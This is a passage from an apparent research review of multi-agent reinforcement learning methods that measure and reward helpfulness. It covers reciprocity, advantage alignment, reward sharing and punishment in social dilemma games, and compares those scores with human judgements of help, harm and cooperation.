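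The overall winner was Lee and colleagues' own method, in which a neural network learns how an agent should update its policy. In deployment, it uses only the agent's payoffs and what the agent observes during play. When the method played the Prisoner's Dilemma against an ordinary learner, by the end the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the method in 16.4%. Two copies of the method cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds. A method can evidently cooperate with copies of itself and still exploit simpler agents. In Zhou and colleagues' results, at least, Reciprocators mostly don't exploit simpler agents, except during the bad phase of the cycle.

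### Multiplying advantages

Zhou and colleagues chose the product of influence received and influence given because it encourages repayment. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a similar product mathematically. They assume that the other agent is more likely to take an action the higher its Q-value, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. An agent that changes its own policy changes those Q-values, and so changes what the other agent does. Taking this into account amounts to replacing the agent's advantage $A^1_t$ with

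$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets is positive if play has recently gone well for the agent, which makes the agent more likely to take actions associated with a positive advantage for the other player, $A^2_t$. If play has gone badly, the agent becomes less likely to take those actions.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent had an advantage of +2 on the previous step and none before that. It now takes an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and +1 for the other player. The new advantage is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 1 = +0.62, so the agent learns to repeat the action even though it lowers its own expected return. If the previous advantage had been −2, the new advantage would be −2.62, and the agent would learn to avoid the action.

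These are advantages and not influences, so they include the agent's own good moves. With two players, however, the difference disappears on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with half-and-half players, an agent whose partner cooperates has an advantage of +0.5 if it cooperated itself and +1.5 if it defected. The average is +1, which is the partner's influence. In general,

$$\sum_a \pi^1(a\mid s)\,A^1(s,a,b) = \sum_a \pi^1(a\mid s)\,I_{2\to1}(s,a,b).$$

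The other factor matches too, because $A^2$ and $I_{1\to2}$ differ only by a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. As with COMA, such a baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning. The derivation by Duque and colleagues therefore supports the product that Zhou and colleagues arrived at by intuition. In practice, Duque and colleagues estimate the formula from single trajectories, where the agent's own moves don't average out, so they add noise.

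Unlike a Reciprocator, Advantage Alignment never subtracts what the agent has already repaid, although it lets old events fade. It also has only one sum for all partners. In the many-player version given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the agent's own past advantages multiply the current advantage of every other agent. An agent that has done well because of one neighbour will then treat all its neighbours better, while a Reciprocator can repay each one separately.

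Both methods need some variation in behaviour to get started. Duque and colleagues prove that their extra term vanishes if the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, such as permanent mutual defection. Two Reciprocators that always defect also have no influence on each other by the on-policy measure, so they have nothing to repay.

Duque and colleagues' agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A second test was a bargaining game in which each player submits a claim between 0 and 5 for each item. A player who claims $p$ while the other claims $q$ receives

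$$\frac{p \times \text{value}}{\max(5,\,p+q)}.$$

Suppose two items are each worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. If both players claim 5 for everything, each gets 3. If both are modest, claiming 5 for the item they value more and 1 for the other, each gets about 4.33. A player who claims 5 for everything against a modest partner gets 4.67 and leaves the partner with 2.67, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary learners claimed everything. Learners rewarded for the sum of both scores were modest but let others exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents started with high claims, gradually became modest with each other, and did not give in to a partner that always claimed everything.

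The largest test was a seven-player version of Harvest with five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and no other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the Prisoner's Dilemma result in any of six runs. The fault may lie in their reconstruction of the method, since no code was released for that game and the original paper doesn't give its payoffs. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless uses the method to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

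### Sharing reward with a helpful co-player

A Reciprocator can repay a partner only with the moves that the game offers. LASE agents can also transfer reward directly. After each step, agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a share $w^{ij}$ of the reward it has just received:

$$w^{ij} = \frac{I_{j\to i}(s,\mathbf{a})}{(N-1)\,\big(\max_b Q_i - \min_b Q_i\big)}$$

The numerator of the share is $j$'s influence on $i$'s return. The denominator contains the gap between the best and the worst that $j$ could have done for $i$, which Pieroth and colleagues use to measure impact. If the influence is negative, the share is set to zero. Gifts transfer reward between agents without changing the total. With $N$ players, no co-player can get more than $1/(N-1)$ of an agent's reward, so the agent can't give away more than it has.

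Dividing by the range removes the effect of a favour's size on the share. A co-player that could have lowered the agent's return by 10 points gets the same share as one that could have lowered it by 0.1, if both make the same relative choice. When a co-player's actions barely affect the agent's return, small errors in the Q-values can produce large gifts. An agent also has nothing to share when a co-player cleans the river if the agent earns no reward in that step.

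#### Seeing from the co-player's position

To calculate the baseline, a LASE agent needs the probability that its co-player would take each action, but it can't see the co-player's policy or the co-player's view of the map. So Kong and colleagues give it a perspective-taking module with two neural networks. The first estimates the co-player's view from the agent's own view and the co-player's identity. The second, a policy trained on the agent's own game rewards, uses that estimate to predict what the co-player will do.

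The agent thus predicts the co-player's action by working out what it would do itself if it saw what the co-player sees. The first network's training loss combines two errors. The mismatch between the predicted action and the co-player's actual action has a weight of 0.9. The difference between the imagined view and the agent's real one has a weight of 0.1 and keeps the imagined map recognisable.

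### What a reliable cooperator earns

With two players and two actions, the size of a gift has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the probability that the co-player cooperates, and suppose the agent predicts it correctly. If the co-player cooperates, its influence is

$$Q(C) - \big[p\,Q(C) + (1-p)\,Q(D)\big] = (1-p)\big[Q(C)-Q(D)\big].$$

The range is $Q(C)-Q(D)$, so the share for cooperation is $1-p$. For defection, the formula gives $-p$, which becomes zero. The appendix by Kong and colleagues gives the same values, $1-\hat\theta$ and $-\hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ is the predicted probability of cooperation. These values don't depend on the agent's own action.

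A co-player that cooperates with probability $p$ receives a fraction $1-p$ of the agent's reward whenever it cooperates. That fraction is half for a co-player that cooperates half the time, 1% for one that cooperates 99% of the time, and zero for one that always cooperates. Averaged over all rounds, the fraction is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p = 1/2$.

This also limits how much two LASE agents can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kong and colleagues used payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability $p$.

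- If the partner cooperates, an agent that also cooperates gets 1, since the gifts cancel out. An agent that defects gets 1.2 but gives away a share of $1-p$, which leaves $1.2p$.
- If the partner defects, an agent that cooperates gets −0.2 plus a gift of $1.2(1-p)$, and an agent that defects gets 0.

Cooperating is better by $1-1.2p$ in both cases, so an agent gains from it only while $p$ is below about 0.83. In the experiment, two LASE agents settled at about 0.93, while ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. The difference may arise because the trained agents remember the previous round, while the calculation ignores memory. Either way, cooperation stops short of 1 because the incentive to cooperate disappears as cooperation becomes expected.

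#### A cooperator, a defector and a random agent

One of Kong and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict this. They put a LASE agent into Cleanup with three agents that followed fixed rules: one always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The cleaner received the largest gifts, followed by the random agent and then the apple collector. If the predictions had been perfect, the cleaner would have received nothing, because its behaviour was steady, and the random agent would have received the most.

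The likely explanation is that the agent keeps underestimating how often others clean. It predicts their actions with a policy trained on its own reward, and a selfish policy rarely cleans. The agent can adjust the imagined view to fit a co-player better, but it can't give that co-player different motives. In effect, LASE compares the cleaner partly with a selfish actor, so steady help still earns credit.

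Another result fits this explanation. When Kong and colleagues replaced the imagined views with the co-players' real ones, the gift weight fell from 0.346 to 0.295 in Cleanup and from 0.222 to 0.193 in Coins. If the explanation is right, LASE's ability to recognise a reliably cooperative co-player depends on a flaw in its predictor, and a better predictor could lead LASE to give that co-player less.

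### Gifts and fairness in Cleanup

Kong and colleagues also tried LASE with a uniform baseline, which skips the predictions.

| Game | Gift weight, LASE | Gift weight, uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0.222 | 0.343 |
| Cleanup | 0.346 | 0.457 |
| Snowdrift | 0.234 | 0.354 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.072 | 0.081 |

In the grid version of Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives every agent 6 points and takes 4 from the agent that clears it. The uniform baseline led to larger gifts, because it doesn't adjust to co-players' habits, and to only slightly worse group rewards. Kong and colleagues count LASE's smaller gifts as an advantage because they achieve the same cooperation.

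The paper describes these numbers as means, but the Cleanup figure can't be the mean share per co-player, which can't exceed one third with four players. The formula in the paper's appendix adds up the weights of all pairs of agents. If the reported numbers are these sums, the average agent gave away about 9% of its reward in Cleanup and 11% in Coins.

In the Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues examined most closely, one agent did all the cleaning and the other three ate apples. The cleaner earned nothing from the game but received the most gifts. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini index, so 1 means equal rewards. LASE scored 0.802, while a group in which every agent learned from the total reward scored 0.496 but earned more overall.

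Most of this gap in fairness probably comes from how many agents ate, rather than from gifts. The measure is 0.75 when three of four agents earn the same and the fourth earns nothing, and 0.5 when two earn the same and the others earn nothing. In the group trained on total reward, only two agents earned anything. With three agents eating, each would have to give only 5% of its reward to the cleaner to raise the score from 0.75 to LASE's 0.802. Ordinary learners scored higher than LASE, at 0.824, but only because they all earned next to nothing. As Kong and colleagues point out, a fairness score is useful only alongside the rewards.

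The LASE paper's best evidence that its agent changes others' behavior comes from a group of one LASE agent and three ordinary learners. Four ordinary learners earn almost nothing in Cleanup. With a LASE agent in the group, one of the three ordinary learners learned to clean the river, while the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. When an agent trained on the group's total reward took the LASE agent's place, it raised the group's earnings by about as much, but it cleaned the river itself and collected no apples.

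With LASE, an ordinary learner did work it would otherwise have left undone, as one also did among the imitator agents of Eccles and colleagues. But LASE needs a way to transfer reward, which the original game doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues object to such methods for this reason.

### Punishing harm as well

LASE ignores harm because it sets negative shares to zero. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with LASE, agents fine co-players in proportion to how harmful an action is. Each fine reduces the punisher's reward by as much as the target's.

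To judge harm, an agent trains a network to choose the co-player's action that would hurt it most, with a bonus for keeping the choices varied. Trained perfectly, the network gives each action $b$ a probability of

$$\sigma(b) \propto \exp\big(-r^i(b)/\beta\big),$$

where $r^i(b)$ is the agent's own reward if the co-player takes action $b$, and $\beta$ here is the weight of the bonus. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. Suppose one of the co-player's four moves in Coins takes the agent's coin, at a cost of 2 points, and $\beta$ is 1. That move gets a probability of 0.71 and the other three get 0.10 each, so only the first draws a fine.

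This calculation doesn't depend on the co-player's habits, so a partner that always takes coins is judged as harshly as one that takes a coin for the first time. An on-policy baseline wouldn't treat the two alike. But the network accounts only for the current reward. In Cleanup, it would miss the harm done by an agent that lets the river fill with waste, and Tang and colleagues did not include that game among the four they used.

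The agents also fine a co-player less often if earlier fines haven't reduced its defections, to avoid wasting points on a partner that doesn't respond. In Coins, groups of these agents earned a total of 24.6 points, compared with 0.01 without the network that detects harm. Removing the adjustment for ineffective fines made almost no difference, presumably because there is little to punish when all the agents learn to cooperate.

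The success in Coins depends a lot on the size of the fine. Taking a coin gains a player 1 point, and Tang and colleagues set the full fine at 1.1, so a player that is certain to be fined loses 0.1 by defecting. They chose the fine in each game to offset what a defector could gain, so someone has to know that amount beforehand.

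## Does a high score agree with other judgements of help?

A training signal can produce cooperation even if it is partly wrong, as LASE's gifts to a steady cleaner suggest. The success of reciprocating agents therefore doesn't show whether influence on return identifies the actions that help. Testing this requires comparing the score with another judgement of which actions help. In the game Coins, the niceness network passed a simple test of this kind by giving its lowest score to taking the other player's coins. Other tests come from team games, from studies of people working with AI partners, and from psychology.

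### Doors that lead to reward

Value of Interaction includes the partner's curiosity bonuses, because Wang and colleagues designed it to help a team explore when rewards are rare. In the mazes, the bonus for the $N$th visit to a state is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Early in training, an agent therefore scores well for letting its partner into an unfamiliar room, whatever the room contains.

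The maze with the switches has one switch in each of its two rooms, and the team earns 1,000 points only when both agents have reached the second room. One agent has to hold the first switch while the other goes through, and the other then has to hold the second switch in return. Wang and colleagues trained some agents with Value of Interaction and others with their information-only reward for changing the probability of the partner's next state. For comparison they trained:

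- ordinary learners, with and without curiosity
- a single controller for both agents
- COMA and the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, both with curiosity added
- a method that adds the partner's expected return to an agent's reward without subtracting a baseline

Each method had five training runs.

Agents with either influence reward learned to let each other through, and they learned it far sooner than agents trained with the few other methods that worked. The single controller also succeeded, but COMA, social influence and the method without a baseline did not. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of the method without a baseline to noise, because a partner's expected return also changes when the partner itself explores.

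In this maze, the information-only reward highlighted the switches and the door within 100 training updates, while Value of Interaction took about 2,100. Value of Interaction also depends on what the next room is worth, which the agents have to learn first. The maze's only door is worth opening, so the agents gain nothing by waiting to learn the room's value.

A second maze has four rooms. The switch in the left-hand room opens all three doors to the rooms on the right, and each of those rooms has a switch for its own door. One agent can therefore affect the other's movements through six switch-door pairs, but only two of them are useful because only the upper right room contains a reward.

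After 7,400 updates, the information-only reward was still about equally high at all three doors. Value of Interaction was noisy at first but singled out the two useful pairs as the curiosity bonuses faded. Agents trained with it also performed better.

This is good evidence that a score based on expected return can separate useful effects from useless ones, because the designers had decided in advance which doors mattered. However, Wang and colleagues only show the agreement on maps of the scores and don't measure it. The method for these mazes counts every transition the agents have seen, which took 1.6 gigabytes of memory per agent in the two-room maze. A neural network needed far less memory in that maze, but its scores were noisier and the agents learned slightly more slowly.

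The same pattern held in three harder games. In one, two agents had to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time, and the comparison methods earned hardly any reward. In the other two, agents could collect small treasures separately or risk attacking a beast together for a much larger reward. Across all the games, the information-only reward did better when every way of affecting a partner helped with the task, and Value of Interaction did better otherwise.

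All these teams shared one reward, so an agent never had to choose between its own return and its partner's. The results are also weaker evidence about value influence, which does not count getting into position.

### Handovers in a cooking game

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high shared reward is enough evidence that teammates help each other. They studied people and AI partners in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver onion soup. They looked for places where one player's action made the other player's action possible, rather than estimating returns.

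They describe each action by its preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, $\text{add}(a)$, which it makes true. An action by player $j$ and a later action by player $i$ are interdependent if

$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}).$$

For example, one player puts an onion on the counter, and the other can then pick it up. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup, the giver does not get it back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before. The last two conditions exclude cases where the players just pass the onion back and forth.

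Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people from their university, five of them for a pilot. Each played 16 rounds with AI partners trained by four methods meant to produce agents that can work with strangers. In one kitchen, the players had to pass things to each other to make soup. In the other, each could make soup alone, but passing onions across a central counter was more efficient.

| AI partner | Reward, passing optional | Constructive interdependencies, passing optional | Reward, passing required | Constructive interdependencies, passing required |
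|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 when passing was required and 0.19 when it was optional. The mismatch between reward and interdependence was even clearer when agents played with copies of themselves in the second kitchen. Pairs of COLE agents and pairs of HSP agents both earned 120 points, but the COLE pairs had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pairs had 1.8.

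The 0.81 is weaker evidence than it seems, because teams earned almost exactly 5 points per constructive interdependence with each of the four partners, presumably because every soup needed the same few things passed across. The kitchen where passing was optional is the better test, and there the reward is a poor measure of how much the players relied on each other.

AI partners in that kitchen also missed 70% to 98% of their chances to build on something a person did, depending on the training method, compared with 37% to 41% in the other kitchen. One such chance came when a person put an onion on the counter.

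Biswas and colleagues conclude that these agents cooperate poorly when they don't have to cooperate. That may be right, but their measure doesn't count help that involves no handover. A player who steps out of a narrow passage can save a partner several moves without making any of the partner's listed actions possible. Influence on return would count this as help, but would be close to zero for passing an onion to someone already standing at the onion dispenser, which their measure can still count as a constructive interdependence.

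A result from Biswas and colleagues supports this distinction. When they added a reward for constructive interdependence during training, agents produced more of it, but the task reward stayed about the same. In a team with a shared reward, a handover that helps the partner should raise the team's reward, so the extra handovers apparently did little good on balance. Biswas and colleagues still count this as a success because cooperation rose without lowering the task reward.

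The participants' impressions are consistent with this. After each round they rated statements from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. In the kitchen where passing was optional, "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" averaged 3.33 and a statement that the partner had tried to work with them averaged 3.31, both significantly above neutral. Biswas and colleagues see this as a reason not to rely on impressions, since the game records show so little mutual reliance. But people may also have noticed kinds of help that the handover count leaves out. Calculating each partner's influence on return from the same records could help decide between the two explanations.

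### Intention and difference made

People judging whether someone helped may consider the person's intention as well as the difference they made. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg used short animations to separate the two. A red player tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue player, who wants red either to succeed or to fail, can move one of the boxes on the grid.

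Their model of how people judge blue has two parts:

1. **Intention.** The model works backwards from blue's moves to the goal that would best explain them. A helpful blue counts red's reward as its own, and a hindering blue counts it with the sign reversed.
2. **Difference made.** The model removes blue from the game, simulates red's play 1,000 times, and records how often the outcome changes.

It then predicts how responsible people will hold blue for red's success or failure:

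$$\text{responsibility}=\alpha+\beta_1\cdot\text{intention}+\beta_2\cdot\text{difference made}$$

The first experiment used 30 animations and 200 participants, split into four groups of 50. One group judged blue's intention, another whether red would have succeeded without blue, a third blue's effort, and the last blue's responsibility. All answers were on scales from 0 to 100. The second experiment had 150 participants, and the players in its animations reasoned about each other, so blue could pretend to help. In one animation, blue walks to a box and picks it up as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it was.

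The table shows how closely each version of the model matched the average responsibility ratings.

| Version of the model | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and difference made | 0.74 | not tested |
| Visible features, such as number of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

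These correlations use the other groups' ratings of intention and difference made, rather than the simulated values. The simulations also predicted those ratings well, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97.

The weights changed a lot between experiments. In the first, raising the rating for difference made from 10 to 90 added 20 points to the predicted responsibility, and the same change in intention added 55. In the second, these changes added 44 and 30 points. Individuals also varied, and the full model fit best for 30 of the 50 people who judged responsibility in the first experiment but only 14 of 50 in the second. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less sure of both intentions and outcomes in the second experiment, and so relied on different cues.

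The results support the general idea of comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, people thought blue was about equally likely to be helping in two of the first experiment's animations, and that it put in about the same effort in both. But red needed blue's help in only one of them, and people gave blue more responsibility for the success in that one.

These experiments, however, use a different comparison from value influence. Wu and colleagues remove blue from the game, whereas value influence keeps the actor in and averages over what it usually does. Participants in the first two experiments also saw a new blue player each time, so they could not compare its behaviour with what it usually did.

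A third experiment, with 100 people, comes closer to testing the effect of habit. Half of them saw the same pair of players in two rounds, with blue behaving the same way both times, and half saw only the second round. Red failed in every second round. When blue had hindered red, people who saw both rounds held blue about 22 points less responsible for the second failure, according to the fitted model. That resembles an on-policy baseline, under which a habitual harm scores close to zero. But Wu and colleagues explain the drop differently, arguing that red should have learned from the first round. Across all the animations, red's responsibility was 73 among people who saw both rounds, compared with 44 among those who saw only the second.

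#### Children's use of the word "help"

Wu and colleagues asked about responsibility, which is not quite the same as help. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) showed 64 three-year-olds a cartoon character that wanted an apple but had a rock in its way. Two other characters each moved a rock, and the children said which one had helped.

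When one character opened a shorter path and the other moved a rock that made no difference, children picked the first character in 61% of answers. When the other character blocked the short path instead, 64% of answers picked the first. Both results are only slightly better than chance, and about half the children first answered "both" when the second rock was irrelevant. When the children themselves chose which of two rocks to move, one opening a short path and the other a long one, they did no better than chance. Either choice helped to some degree, because it let the character reach an apple that it couldn't otherwise reach. In a related study, 12-month-olds showed no sign of expecting a helper to reduce another character's effort.

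The size of the benefit may still matter to younger children in some situations. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, 16-month-olds preferred a character that helped someone up a steep hill over one that helped someone up a shallow hill. They had no clear preference when the characters did a harder or easier task themselves. They also preferred a character that helped the weaker of two climbers. Help presumably saves more effort on a steep hill or for a weak climber, so these preferences fit a score that rises with the benefit to the recipient.

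### A direct test in a mixed-motive game

None of these studies compares value influence in a mixed-motive game with an independent judgement of cooperation, and no other study seems to have done so. The closest is *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), in which 501 people played Coins with trained agents. Two of the four agents had learned only from their own reward, and the other two had also learned to value the other player's reward. One agent of each kind replaced half of its moves with random ones.

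People rated the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones. They still did when McKee and colleagues raised the payoffs by 2, so that taking the other player's coin gave that player 0 instead of −2. The players apparently cared about how the agent's choices compared with each other, not only about whether they lost points.

In the last of the three studies, people played one round and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Each extra point in the warmth rating, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent again. Ratings of warmth and competence together predicted the choice better than the person's score did.

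In the two studies where people compared agents, they also preferred the selfish agent that made random moves to the one that didn't. McKee and colleagues had not expected people to favour less competent partners. The agents' effect on the other player's return may explain this, at least for this pair. An agent that wastes half its moves collects fewer coins, so it probably takes fewer of the other player's.

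Value influence can't reproduce people's ranking of the four agents, though, because it averages zero for every fixed policy. A baseline that is uniform or taken from a fixed reference policy might do much better.

A few additions to this design would test the score directly:

1. Train agents that range from selfish to generous and keep their policies fixed. Use Coins and at least one game where help takes longer to have an effect, such as Cleanup.
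2. Have people play with them, and save the full state of the game at many points.
3. Restart the game from each saved state with every action the agent could have taken. Continue with a model of how the person plays, and average the person's return. These Q-values are enough to calculate the score under several baselines.
4. Ask people how much particular moves helped or harmed them. Ask a separate group what the agent was trying to do, and let the players choose whether to keep their partner.
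5. Check, with new players and new games, whether the scores predict these answers better than the points won or lost at that moment do.

The most informative comparison would be between people's ratings of identical moves by agents with different habits. Suppose two agents each leave a person's coin alone, which saves the person 2 points. One agent takes such coins half the time and the other takes them one time in ten. With an on-policy baseline, the first agent scores +1 for leaving the coin and the second scores +0.2. With a uniform baseline, both score +1. If people who know both agents' habits rate the two moves as equally helpful, the on-policy baseline is the wrong one for measuring help, even if it is useful for training.

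## When is raising another's return not cooperation?

A high-scoring action might not be cooperative, even if the score perfectly matched people's ratings of help, because the score measures only the change in one recipient's expected return. It leaves out what the actor gave up, whom else the action affected and why the actor chose it.

### Help that costs the helper nothing

When the red player in Coins leaves a blue coin alone, it saves the blue player 2 points. How many points red gives up depends on what else it could collect in the same time.

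| What red could collect instead | Change in red's return | Change in blue's return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | +2 |
| One red coin | 0 | +2 |
| Two red coins | +1 | +2 |

Red makes a sacrifice only when there is nothing else to collect, but blue gains the same 2 points in every case.

Biologists classify social behaviour by its effects on both the individual and others. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, asked whether an individual and its neighbours gain or lose fitness, which depends on how many of their offspring reach adulthood. This gives four types of behaviour, two of which Hamilton called altruistic and selfish. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, use all four names below. The examples come from the games described earlier.

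| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit: leaving a blue coin to collect two red ones | Selfishness: taking the other player's coin |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism: cooperating in the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma | Spite: an unprovoked fine in Cleanup |

West and colleagues judge costs and benefits over a whole lifetime, so an action's later effects can change its type. Cooperating in a one-step Prisoner's Dilemma is altruism, but cooperating against tit-for-tat in the repeated game with $\gamma=0.96$ is a mutual benefit, because a single defection lowers both players' returns.

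West and colleagues call a behaviour cooperation only if it benefits a recipient and natural selection favours it at least partly for that reason. An elephant's dung feeds dung beetles, but producing it isn't cooperation because the elephant would do so anyway. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste are not cooperating either. They would be if one species evolved to produce more waste because a well-fed partner gave it more food in return.

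For learning agents, training takes the place of natural selection. An experimenter can break the link between the recipient's benefit and the actor's reward, continue training and see whether the behaviour survives. Eccles and colleagues came close to this when they removed the imitators from Cleanup and the innovator's cleaning declined. A red player that goes after two red coins would fail this test because it would do the same if blue did not exist.

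A simpler remedy is to report the actor's influence on its own return next to its influence on the recipient's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when an actor who cooperates with probability $p$ does cooperate, its influence is $-(1-p)$ on its own return and $2(1-p)$ on the recipient's. Both numbers move toward zero as $p$ increases, but the recipient still gains 2 points for each point the actor loses. With only two actions, this ratio doesn't depend on how often the actor chooses each one, unless it always chooses the same one.

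Hamilton used the same ratio to work out when altruism can evolve. Siblings share half their genes by descent, so a tendency to help them spreads only if they gain more than twice what the helper loses. If the payoffs in this Prisoner's Dilemma were fitness instead of points, cooperating with a sibling would break even.

### A willing partner in the Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The row player's payoff comes first.

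| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a player gains nothing by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag, so the motive for defecting is fear of hunting it alone rather than greed.

Suppose the actor hunts the stag half the time. If the partner also hunts the stag, the actor's choice to hunt it has a value influence of +2, because the partner gets 4 instead of an average of 2. If the partner hunts a hare, the partner gets 3 whatever the actor does, so the same choice has a value influence of 0, even though the actor gave up 3 points to make cooperation possible.

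One reply is to score an action by its average effect over what the partner might do, instead of by its actual result. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $q$, hunting the stag scores $2q$. When $q = 3/4$, the score is +1.5, whether or not the partner hunts the stag this time. Niceness already works this way if the actor's state doesn't show what the partner is doing.

This doesn't help with a partner who always hunts hares, because the score is still zero. Two such hunters have no influence on each other's return under any baseline built from their available actions, so a reciprocating agent has no influence to reciprocate. This may partly explain why Reciprocators came last in the Stag Hunt tournament run by Lee and colleagues.

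An actor might keep hunting the stag to persuade its partner to join in. If the partner changes its policy only in training, after seeing the actor do this several times, the score does not include the actor's effect on that change.

### Harm to third parties

Two agents in Harvest might leave the best apples for each other and take all the apples from a third agent's corner of the map. Suppose each favour raises the partner's return by 3 points and lowers the third agent's by 2.

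| Actor | Influence on A | Influence on B | Influence on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +3 | −2 |
| B | +3 | – | −2 |

An observer who looks only at A and B sees two agents helping each other. Adding up all four scores doesn't reveal C's loss of 4 points either, because the total is +2.

Whether a reciprocating agent A would join in harming C depends on which agents it keeps a balance with. If A is one of Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators and keeps a balance with C, repeatedly harming C reduces A's reciprocal reward. If A keeps a balance only with B, its reciprocal reward does not discourage it from harming C.

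Third parties can also suffer without any exchange of favours. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user on a small grid shared with a simulated bystander. The assistants could move boxes, which block people's way. The researchers measured empowerment, which is how strongly a person's actions determine the state of the world a few steps later, here three. They compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random.

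The trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on their abilities and what they had learned to maximise. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. Those that inferred the user's goal and pursued it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, while those that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistants froze the bystander because they treated its movements as interference. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant left in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

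They also trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly.

#### Two actors and one loss

Scores can also fail to add up when two actors affect the same recipient. Suppose A and B each leave a box in C's doorway, and C loses 6 points if it is shut in. For each actor, the table compares leaving a box with leaving none while the other's box stays in place.

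| | A's score | B's score | Sum | C's actual loss | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box blocks the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Only two boxes block the door | −6 | −6 | −12 | 6 | −3 |

If one box is enough to trap C, both agents appear blameless, because removing either box alone would not free C. If trapping C takes two boxes, each agent gets the blame for the whole loss.

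The Shapley value avoids both errors by averaging each agent's effect over the orders in which the boxes could arrive. If one box is enough, the first to arrive lowers C's return by 6 points and the second has no effect. If it takes two, the second lowers C's return by 6 points. Each agent's box arrives first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so the agent's share is −3 in both situations.

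Triantafyllou and colleagues take the part of an action's effect that passes through agents' later behaviour and use the Shapley value to divide it among those agents. They require the shares to add up to the whole, a property called efficiency. This method takes more computation because a program has to estimate the effect of every combination of agents, and ten agents have 1,024 combinations.

Shapley shares measure how much of C's loss each actor caused, but not whether B's gain makes up for that loss, which requires comparing recipients. Reporting the effect on each recipient separately is safer, because a gain for one then doesn't hide a loss for another.

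### Points that cannot be compared

Comparing effects on different recipients requires a common unit. Hamilton used the number of adult offspring, but points from two different reward functions have no such unit. If a designer multiplies all of one agent's rewards by ten, that agent still prefers the same policies, but the way its gains and losses compare with another agent's can change completely.

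Suppose a Reciprocator and its partner have each taken one of the other's coins, and each theft scores −2.

| Rewards | Influence received | Influence given | Balance (received minus given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Partner's rewards multiplied by ten | −2 | −20 | +18 |
| Reciprocator's rewards multiplied by ten | −20 | −2 | −18 |

Neither player owes the other anything in the original game. The change to the partner's rewards leaves the Reciprocator owing its partner a great deal, and the change to its own rewards gives it a reason to retaliate, even though neither player has behaved any differently.

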